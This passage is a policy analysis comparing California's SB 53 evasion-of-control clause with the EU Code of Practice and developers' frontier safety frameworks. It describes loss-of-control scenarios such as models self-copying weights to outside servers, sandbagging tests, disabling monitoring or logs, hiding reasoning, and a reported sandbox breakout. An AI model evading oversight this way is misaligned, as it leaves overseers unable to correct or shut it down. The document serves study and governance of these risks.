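The evasion clause was new in SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four kinds of "critical harm", and none of them mentioned evading control. Three concerned weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and criminal conduct by a model with limited human oversight. The fourth covered other grave harms of comparable severity. An earlier version of that bill defined "hazardous capability" instead. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that definition followed the same pattern and also had no separate item for evasion.

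SB 1047 was nevertheless partly about control. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the bill as a response to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", among other dangers. The bill addressed this danger mainly by requiring a built-in full shutdown and through its definition of a safety incident. That definition included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of model weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill thus treated loss of control as a possible cause of the four harms, not as a separate category.

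SB 53 already covered models evading control in its version of 27 March 2025, which Senate Judiciary staff analysed for a hearing in April. That version protected whistleblowers who reported a "critical risk", and a model evading control was one of four ways such a risk could arise. The Governor's working group didn't publish its final report until June, so the report can't be the source of the clause, although it did strengthen the case for it. A press release on the California Senate's website quotes the report's finding that evidence of "loss of control concerns" had grown since March.

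The wording around the clause changed more than the clause itself:

| Version | Casualties | Property damage | Number of events | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million | Includes a "series of cyberattacks" | None, but a catch-all for comparable harms |
| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No single-incident condition in the committee's summary | A model evading its developer or user |
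| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | The capacity to evade its developer or user |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | A model evading its developer or user |

The lower casualty figure broadens the definition, while the single-incident condition narrows it. The July version defined evasion as a "dangerous capability", something a model could do. When legislators merged that term into "catastrophic risk", they returned to describing what a model does. The committee's September analysis still described all three items as capabilities that once required expert-level knowledge. That fits weapons and cyberattacks but makes little sense for evasion, because evading an AI developer's control was never a task for human experts.

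The bill also lost a provision that would have complemented the clause. In July, Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring developers to tell the public whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to have that ability. The enacted law treats evasion as a catastrophic risk but contains neither requirement.

The clause's origin in a whistleblower bill is also why it appears twice in SB 53. The second copy, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, covers any "foundation model", not only frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer who handles these risks could therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a model trained below the 10^26 threshold, even though the safety framework need not cover that model.

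### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The California Assembly committee described the two states' definitions of risk as similar, but it used the same sentence in July and September, even though SB 53's definition had changed considerably in between. The comparison is therefore too general to show that the RAISE Act contained an evasion clause. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that, unlike SB 53, the New York bill as then proposed required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. SB 53 requires only a foreseeable risk of a material contribution to harm, so an unlikely but foreseeable escape could meet its test but not New York's.

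The committee's comparison predates later amendments to the RAISE Act and doesn't cover Illinois's SB 315, so it doesn't show whether either state's current text copies the evasion clause. Small differences from California's wording could matter a great deal. For example, a law with the same evasion clause that also covered a "course of conduct" would include the 60 hospital deaths described above much more easily.

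### The two definitions side by side

The Code's definition is broader in most respects, but SB 53's may be broader when a model evades its user's control but not its developer's. Where the wording of either text is ambiguous, the table gives the most plausible reading.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Risks from losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A foreseeable and material risk of catastrophic harm from an incident in which a frontier model evades control |
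| Who loses control | "Humans", without specifying which | The frontier developer or the user; losing either one's control is probably enough |
| Cause | Eight possible origins, such as deception and self-replication, with room for others | The model's own behaviour, probably without any need for intent |
| Level of harm | None in the definition, though the AI Act's test of significant impact on the EU market guides interpretation in cases of doubt | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
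| Time frame | No limit, so a gradual loss of control can count | A single incident; harm may follow later, but harm from separate incidents does not add up |
| Exclusions | None in the definition | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute; losses in equity value do not count as damage |

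## What must a developer do once loss of control is a listed risk?

Under the Code, a signatory must estimate how likely and how harmful a loss of control would be, and it may not go ahead with a model unless it finds the risk acceptable. SB 53 is less demanding. It requires a large frontier developer to publish its approach to catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading control, and to follow that approach.

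### From scenarios to an estimate

Samwald and colleagues set out a full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. During development, the signatory runs lighter tests at "trigger points" it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or the model's first access to a new tool.

For each listed risk, the full assessment begins with scenarios (Measure 2.2). The signatory decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and level of detail are appropriate. In a loss-of-control scenario, for example, a model doing a company's programming might find a password in a file, copy its own weights to a rented server and keep running there after engineers shut down the original.

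Commitment 3 then has five elements, which may overlap or repeat:

1. The signatory gathers information that doesn't depend on the particular model, for instance from research, past incidents and expert interviews.
2. It evaluates the model. In this scenario, testers would check whether the model can find the password and set up the server, and whether it tries to do so when nobody has asked.
3. It models the risk by tracing the path from the model's behaviour to the harm. The escaped copy might need money to pay for the server, for example, and would have to avoid notice.
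4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
5. It monitors the model after release, for example through user reports or by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

Appendix 3 requires test methods that minimise the risk of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. Testers must also have adequate access to the model, which may include its chain of thought, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards.

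Signatories can express the estimate in words instead of numbers. One of the Code's examples combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Allowing this is understandable for a risk with so little history, but two signatories could both write "unlikely" and mean very different probabilities.

### Capability tiers for a risk that depends on behaviour

A signatory defines systemic risk tiers under Measure 4.1 to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must define them in terms of capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, the signatory can use different criteria, unless it is one of the four specified risks. Loss of control is one of those four, so it must have capability tiers, even though much of the risk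 depends on what a model tends to do.

Suppose a signatory places a model in a tier if it can copy itself to an outside server in at least half of the tests where testers tell it to. Two models reach this tier. Without that instruction, the first never tries to copy itself, and the second tries in one of every 50 runs. The second is more dangerous, but both are in the same tier because it is defined only by capability.

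Developers have good reason to assess capabilities first, because a reliable finding that a model cannot copy itself rules out self-copying, whatever the model's inclinations. Once a model has the ability, safety depends on its behaviour and the safeguards around it. A model could also sandbag, deliberately underperforming on tests so that it appears to lack an ability it has.

A signatory that adds propensities to its tiers must then measure them. If testers run a model 1,000 times and it never tries to copy itself, they can be 95% confident only that it would try in fewer than about 0.3% of runs (three divided by the number of tests). If customers run the model a million times a day, it could still try up to 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which testers cannot take for granted.

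Even if a signatory leaves propensities out of its tiers, it can hardly ignore them when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The decision must take the risk analysis into account, and the probability of harm depends partly on what the model tends to do. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a signatory could argue that "and/or" lets it test capabilities alone. That argument would be weak for a model that had already reached a high capability tier, because without propensity tests the signatory would have little evidence that the risk was acceptable. The signatory must also include a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. For example, it might treat the next tier as reached once the model succeeds in 35% of tests instead of 50%.

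### The rule against going ahead

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule therefore applies to training and internal use as well as release. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

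The signatory applies criteria it wrote itself, which weakens the rule. But it must justify those criteria in its safety framework and describe in advance, at a high level, which safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If it later relaxes its criteria, it must record how and why in a changelog, and the AI Office can see the change.

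The Code requires "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't prescribe a fixed set. Its examples include monitoring a model's outputs, releasing it to a few vetted users first, and defending against a model that undermines the other safeguards. The security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat. They call for sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to make it harder for a model to copy out its own weights. OpenAI's models broke out of such an environment in July 2026, so a signatory would need to show that its sandbox can contain the particular model inside it.

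A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since thieves would gain little, but it makes less sense for a model that escapes by itself, because a better model elsewhere does not make the escaped one easier to stop. The signatory would still have to keep the risk acceptable through its other safeguards.

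A signatory must use independent outside evaluators unless its model is no riskier than another that has already passed the process, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

The signatory must document all of this in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results. It also covers matters directly relevant to loss of control, such as whether the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

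### A framework the developer writes and must follow

Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lists ten subjects that the safety framework must cover. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, and the review of risks before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own thresholds. Like the Code's tiers, they concern capabilities, but they need not be measurable or include one that the model has not reached. The law also does not specify what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. If a developer promises in its framework to add monitoring once a model can work unsupervised for a week, it must do so, but the law sets no standard for whether that monitoring is enough.

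Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish it, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified model, and the report must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a summary by the law firm DWT, contrasts this public disclosure with the EU AI Act, under which companies disclose directly to regulators. Public disclosure lets outside researchers compare companies, but developers may redact trade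 secrets and security details, so researchers see less than the EU's AI Office, which receives the framework required by the Code unredacted.

### "Circumventing oversight mechanisms"

The tenth subject in the list, section 22757.12(a)(10), deals most directly with loss of control inside a company. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this provision to growing concern about advanced systems that evade their safety controls.

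Circumventing oversight is easier than evading control, because oversight means only watching and checking what a model does. A coding agent that switches off its activity log has circumvented oversight even if engineers can still shut it down. The statute does not define "oversight mechanisms", but the phrase naturally covers logs, automated monitors and rules requiring human approval for certain actions.

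The provision covers only catastrophic risk. An agent switching off a log therefore matters only if this could contribute to harm on the scale the statute requires, for example because the same agent can attack hospital networks. The developer must describe an approach to this risk and follow it, so a model could get around the developer's monitoring without the developer having broken the law.

The quarterly summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may set another reasonable schedule if it informs OES in writing. Developers submit the summaries confidentially through a portal linked from the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", a developer that made none during a quarter might have nothing to summarise. It could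 then be in breach of its own framework if the framework promised regular assessments.

### One model, two sets of deadlines

The table uses the example of a company with annual revenue of $2 billion that has signed the Code. On 4 January 2027, the company starts training its first model above either compute threshold and notifies the Commission. It plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff use the finished model from 1 March, and the company releases it in California and the EU on 1 June. The table leaves out incident reports and assumes no public holidays.

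| When | Document | Recipient | Required by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 January 2027 | Safety framework | The public | SB 53 |
| Approved by 1 February, shared within five business days | Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | The Code |
| By 1 June, on the default schedule | First summary of internal-use risk assessments | OES, in confidence | SB 53 |
| By 1 June | Transparency report | The public | SB 53 |
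| By 1 June | Model Report | AI Office | The Code |
| After the Model Report, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries of the framework and Model Report | The public | The Code |
| By 1 September | Second internal-use summary | OES, in confidence | SB 53 |
| By 1 December | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | AI Office | The Code |

Some of these dates depend on interpretation. SB 53 applies as soon as training starts and gives no grace period for the framework. It also doesn't specify when the first three-month reporting period for OES begins. In the table, that period begins when internal use starts.

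The Code is more flexible about the Model Report. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June. It must still send, without delay, an interim version that explains why the risks are acceptable. It can also skip the December update in some cases, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

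Outside evaluators would need the model by about 4 May to have the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days. Giving them access does not count as deployment under SB 53, so it would not make the transparency report due any earlier.

Between March and May, the Code requires no routine report to the AI Office about the model's internal use. The AI Office might learn the details only from the Model Report, which must describe how the company has used the model. OES could learn about this period slightly earlier, although the company might choose a schedule with the first summary due after the release.

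The duties differ more in substance than in timing. Suppose that in April the model switches off a monitoring program while writing code. The Code would require the company to consider whether the risk was still acceptable and, if not, to stop using the model until it was. SB 53 would require the company to follow its own framework. If the framework requires only that a manager look into such events, the company complies once a manager has done so.

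### Should developers decide how much mitigation is enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 sets no standard for mitigation. A developer could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under the statute to reduce it. It could write in its framework that it does almost nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of the framework.

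SB 53 may require developers to have at least some protocols for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document without any such protocols arguably isn't a framework. But minimal protocols would probably be enough, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) likewise finds no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

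ARI prefers the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. "Reasonable" is vague, but it would let a court find that a developer had done too little, whereas under SB 53 a court can compare a developer's conduct only with its own promises. Other laws may fill part of this gap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and alleges that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

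Defenders of SB 53 reply that legislators did not know enough in 2025 to set a good standard. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later rules and write that it should not be the last word. This argument is stronger for loss of control than for better-understood risks. If the Legislature had required every model to pass a particular shutdown test, developers might have trained models that passed it but resisted shutdown in other situations. Published frameworks let legislators see several approaches before they choose one. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that in February 2026 SB 53's author, Senator Wiener, considered it too early to judge the law.

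The reply works only if the evidence is reliable and reaches the people who write the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the evidence is reliable. In a passage that ARI quotes, it warned that transparency alone is insufficient and that companies' claims must be independently checked. The Legislature removed from SB 53 the audits that would have done this. Developers may also be unaware of the most important facts, such as a model's escape, and so unable to disclose them. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

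The internal-use summaries that developers send to OES are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 expressly allows OES to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Legislators may therefore learn least about internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California's government has moved towards fixed standards with its November 2026 recommendations. Defenders of SB 53 could say that evidence was meant to come first and rules afterwards. But the evidence that moved Newsom seems to have come mainly from the hacking incidents, and less from the documents that SB 53 requires. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he was responding to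 those incidents.

In late November, Newsom announced that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He also planned an executive order so that agencies could prepare to apply the new rules before lawmakers adopted them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The recommendations had not become law by early December, so SB 53 still lets each developer decide how much mitigation is enough.

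## How do developers' own frameworks define loss of control?

A developer's own definition of loss of control matters a great deal under SB 53, because the law mostly holds developers to what they have written. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.)

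A company can define loss-of-control risk by what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, what harm could result, or how well people can still oversee it. The companies compared below mostly define it by ability. They measure whether a model can do things that might lead to a loss of control, such as automating AI research or sabotaging safety work, rather than whether people can still direct, modify and shut down the model.

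### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, since 2023. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's framework uses one definition of systemic risk for both laws: foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Most of this definition comes from SB 53, although OpenAI leaves out serious injuries. Because the thresholds follow the word "including", the definition can also cover lesser harms, as the Code can, but OpenAI doesn't specify which ones count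 as severe.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control also combines elements of the EU Code and SB 53. It covers the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". It also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53 lists such crimes separately from evasion, so OpenAI's category is broader than SB 53's evasion clause.

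A later passage repeats the Code's definition but lists fewer sources of the risk. It includes misalignment, deception and self-improvement (listed twice), and omits self-replication, self-reasoning, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may cover these.

OpenAI divides the risk into three tiers:

| Tier | Work the model can do | Awareness and deception |
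|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at a level close to human experts | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection under various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
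| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

Each tier combines skill at work with skill at deception, and the document does not explain how to classify a model that has only one. A model might write software as well as an expert but fail to hide anything from its monitors. OpenAI could place it in Tier 1 because it cannot evade detection, or in Tier 2 because of its expertise. This ambiguity matters because critics have complained that OpenAI did not apply its tiers.

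The tiers describe abilities, not tendencies. One example for Tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". Testers could check this by telling a model to hide a flaw in a program and seeing whether expert reviewers find it. Whether a model belongs in Tier 3 also depends partly on how good the monitoring is.

OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers contain no numbers. OpenAI writes that they describe capabilities, whereas its cyber tiers seek to "quantify" them. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. A regulator could question whether the tiers meet the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable.

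OpenAI promises safeguards suited to a model's capabilities and use, rather than a particular set for each tier, and it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. Its general security measures include running models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The document doesn't name any model as having reached a tier, but OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. That practice would matter especially for Tier 3, where the danger is that monitoring can't rule out evasion.

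The document's scope is also narrower than that of the Code, which covers development and internal use. The document's risk process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. A model still in testing, like those that broke out in July 2026, might fall outside that process.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development. It treats autonomous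 replication, sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as research topics and sets no comparable thresholds for them.

### Anthropic's thresholds for sabotage and automated research

Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. In a footnote to version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and leaves SB 53's thresholds to separate documents.

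The main developer framework is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's description of it groups "AI sabotage and loss of control" together and says the company evaluates models' capabilities in tiers. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that future legislation define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The two positions are compatible because courts need a legal threshold they can apply, while a company may want its own policy to focus on far larger disasters.

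Splitting the documents could still affect enforcement. SB 53 requires a company to follow its statutory framework, which for Anthropic is the compliance document. A promise that appears only in the RSP may therefore not be enforceable under that duty. The same may be true of promises that appear only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Two thresholds in the RSP deal with control. One covers "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and covertly. The system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

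This threshold depends on how a model is used as well as on its abilities. A model could cross it at a company that lets the model edit the code that trains its successor, but probably not at a company that uses the same model only to draft customer emails. The model does not need any tendency towards sabotage to cross the threshold, because the test is whether it could do the damage if someone directed it to, deliberately or by accident. Its tendencies become relevant when the developer argues that the risk is under control.

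The other threshold concerns automated research and development (R&D). For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, and either of two findings is enough:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate seen without major AI help. It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that further acceleration seems likely.

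Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year, or nine times nine.

Anthropic revised this test in July 2026 to address the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools restored it to normal, the threshold would not be met on this basis, because progress would not have accelerated overall. That is reasonable for a test meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means the supply of chips could determine whether a model crosses the threshold, even if people have the same control over the model either way. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

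For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities, propensities and monitoring in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For automated research, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour, and have an outside party review the results. The RSP also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, including that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

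*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. As a signatory, Anthropic must still satisfy the Code's rule on acceptable risk.

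In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, which concerned automating entry-level AI research. But the company was finding this capability increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted, so it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. A threshold chosen because it is relatively easy to test may become harder to test as models improve.

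### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the Code's idea of control. When the company announced version 3.0 in September 2025, it raised the concern that misaligned models might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares that version and other companies' 2025 frameworks with the Code's specified risks.

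Google DeepMind's framework bases its misalignment thresholds on "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to plan strategically towards a goal, including by deception. A model reaches the lower level when it can understand its situation and hide its actions well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the higher level when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs. Google DeepMind proposes automated monitoring for the lower level but treats safeguards for the higher level as a subject for research. Separate thresholds cover models that greatly accelerate AI research or automate the work of a research team.

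These levels depend on both a model's capability and the state of oversight, much like OpenAI's Tier 3. The earliest version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the Code's third draft, had a similar "deceptive alignment" tier for models that could undermine human control despite active monitoring.

Meta, which has refused to sign the Code, starts with catastrophic outcomes in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It works out scenarios that could produce them, then identifies the capabilities each scenario requires. The threshold depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios. Meta added a section on loss of control in the framework's second version, which it published alongside a report on its model Muse Spark.

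Meta's approach resembles SB 53's because both start with a catastrophe and work back to the model's part in it. It could cover many routes to the same catastrophe, but only if Meta's experts think of them. Meta rates each model as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower", and the rating determines which security measures and other safeguards the model needs before deployment.

Meta deals with propensity separately. It has promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and to test whether they behave that way. This promise is closer to the ordinary meaning of control than most of the thresholds compared here. Even so, a model could fail the shutdown test without Meta concluding that the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

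Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assesses loss of control. A later version of the model reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, which could make it harder to oversee. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that this version remains at the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark. Reviewers on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judged Meta's loss-of-control provisions, along with safety efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, "entirely inadequate".

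xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has the simplest threshold, and the only one of these that measures a propensity. The company will deploy a model only if it is dishonest in less than half of its answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models under pressure contradict what they believe. A number makes the rule easy to check, but a model could lie in 49 of 100 tests and still pass. Dishonesty is also only one route to loss of control. A perfectly honest model could announce that it will not shut down, and then not shut down.

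The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticises xAI's benchmark threshold because it is not tied to any threat scenario or safeguard. According to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), xAI's safeguards against loss of control were training to make models controllable and a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). If a model failed the benchmark, xAI's staff could not tell from the framework which safeguard to strengthen.

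### METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows how a hypothetical developer could write a framework mainly for the Code. METR does not claim that the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level. The November 2025 version copies the Code's definition of loss of control, including all eight origins, and uses two tiers to measure the risk.

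A model reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least 40 hours, or if it speeds up AI development as much as doubling the speed of all the company's AI researchers would. In the August 2025 version, METR set the project length at eight hours. The Code requires at least one tier that a signatory's models have not reached, and raising the project length helps keep this tier ahead of existing models. But a company that keeps raising a tier as its models approach it could postpone the safeguards indefinitely.

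METR's speed test is easier to meet than Anthropic's. METR's tier requires a model to double researchers' speed, while Anthropic's threshold requires it to double the rate of progress. Progress also depends on other things, such as computing power, so a model could reach METR's tier without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

The sabotage tier covers models that could do any of the following inside an AI company:

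- undermine security so that the model can copy itself out
- undermine safety research that the company relies on to prevent catastrophes
- secretly give successor models hidden objectives, in a way that people cannot reverse or do not detect
- subvert monitoring or control mechanisms
- set up lasting rogue copies with substantial computing power or other resources

Testers can't safely wait for a model to do these things, so METR uses six warning signs, any one of which is enough to place a model in the tier. One is the ability to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Another is evidence that a model hides information in its written reasoning, or that its training gave it a reason to. Three more are large gains from extra computing power while the model is running, new designs that make reasoning harder to monitor, and superhuman ability in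 a relevant field such as cybersecurity. The last is evidence that the length of tasks a model can complete no longer predicts how autonomous it is. Placing a model in the tier when this usual measure fails is a sensible precaution against false reassurance.

METR links safeguards to each tier and to each stage of a model's life:

| Stage | AI research tier | Sabotage tier |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Security strong enough to resist theft and self-copying; disclosure of research capabilities to outside parties, including governments and the public | Training that discourages sabotage; reasoning that people can monitor |
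| Before internal use | A safety case, or structured argument, that the model will not sabotage the company or set off unsafe acceleration, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation | Monitoring of reasoning, minimal permissions, human oversight of high-stakes decisions, and publication of the fact that the model has reached the tier |
| Before release | Monitoring of how outsiders use the model to accelerate AI development | Work with customers in high-stakes fields to reduce the risk of sabotage there |

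A regulator can check this. If a company adopted the template and let staff use a model in the research tier without an approved safety case, it would clearly have broken its framework. OpenAI's general promise of appropriate safeguards is harder to enforce.

### The frameworks compared

The table gives the dates of the versions described above. In the last column, "none named" means only that the framework does not identify such a model.

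| Framework | Basis of the definition | Threshold | Safeguards for each level | Model said to have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Capability, plus the state of oversight in Tier 3 | Three tiers without numbers | No | None named |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Capability to improve AI | High and Critical | Yes, in general terms | None named |
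| Anthropic: RSP 3.4, July 2026 | Capability, reliance and access for sabotage; capability or the pace of progress for research | One for sabotage, one for automated research | Yes, as company plans | None named; Claude Opus 4.6 was below the earlier research threshold |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Capability for sabotage and loss of control | Tiers | Not set out in Anthropic's description | None named in Anthropic's description |
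| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Capability and the state of oversight | Two levels of instrumental reasoning, plus research thresholds | Partly | None named |
| Meta: Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Outcome | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Yes, by risk rating | None named |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Propensity to be dishonest | Dishonest in under half of answers on MASK | No | None named |
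| METR: sample framework, November 2025 | Capability | 40-hour projects or a doubling of researchers' speed; six signs of sabotage ability | Yes | Not applicable |

### Why companies measure something else

The best reason to use these substitutes is that people can test them. Anthropic gives this as one reason for starting with AI research, which it considers "more tractable to assess" than other fields. Testers can give a model a research project, see whether it succeeds, and compare the result with human work. A shutdown test is less conclusive because it measures how a model tends to behave.

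An AI's ability to automate research can also give early warning, because a company can measure it while people are still in control. Anthropic argues that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The Code lists autonomous AI research as a possible origin of loss of control.

Companies chose capability-based thresholds before either law existed, and both laws reinforce that choice by requiring them. METR's first comparison of company policies, in August 2024, found thresholds for autonomous replication and automated AI research. When the laws were introduced, companies could adapt tests they were already running.

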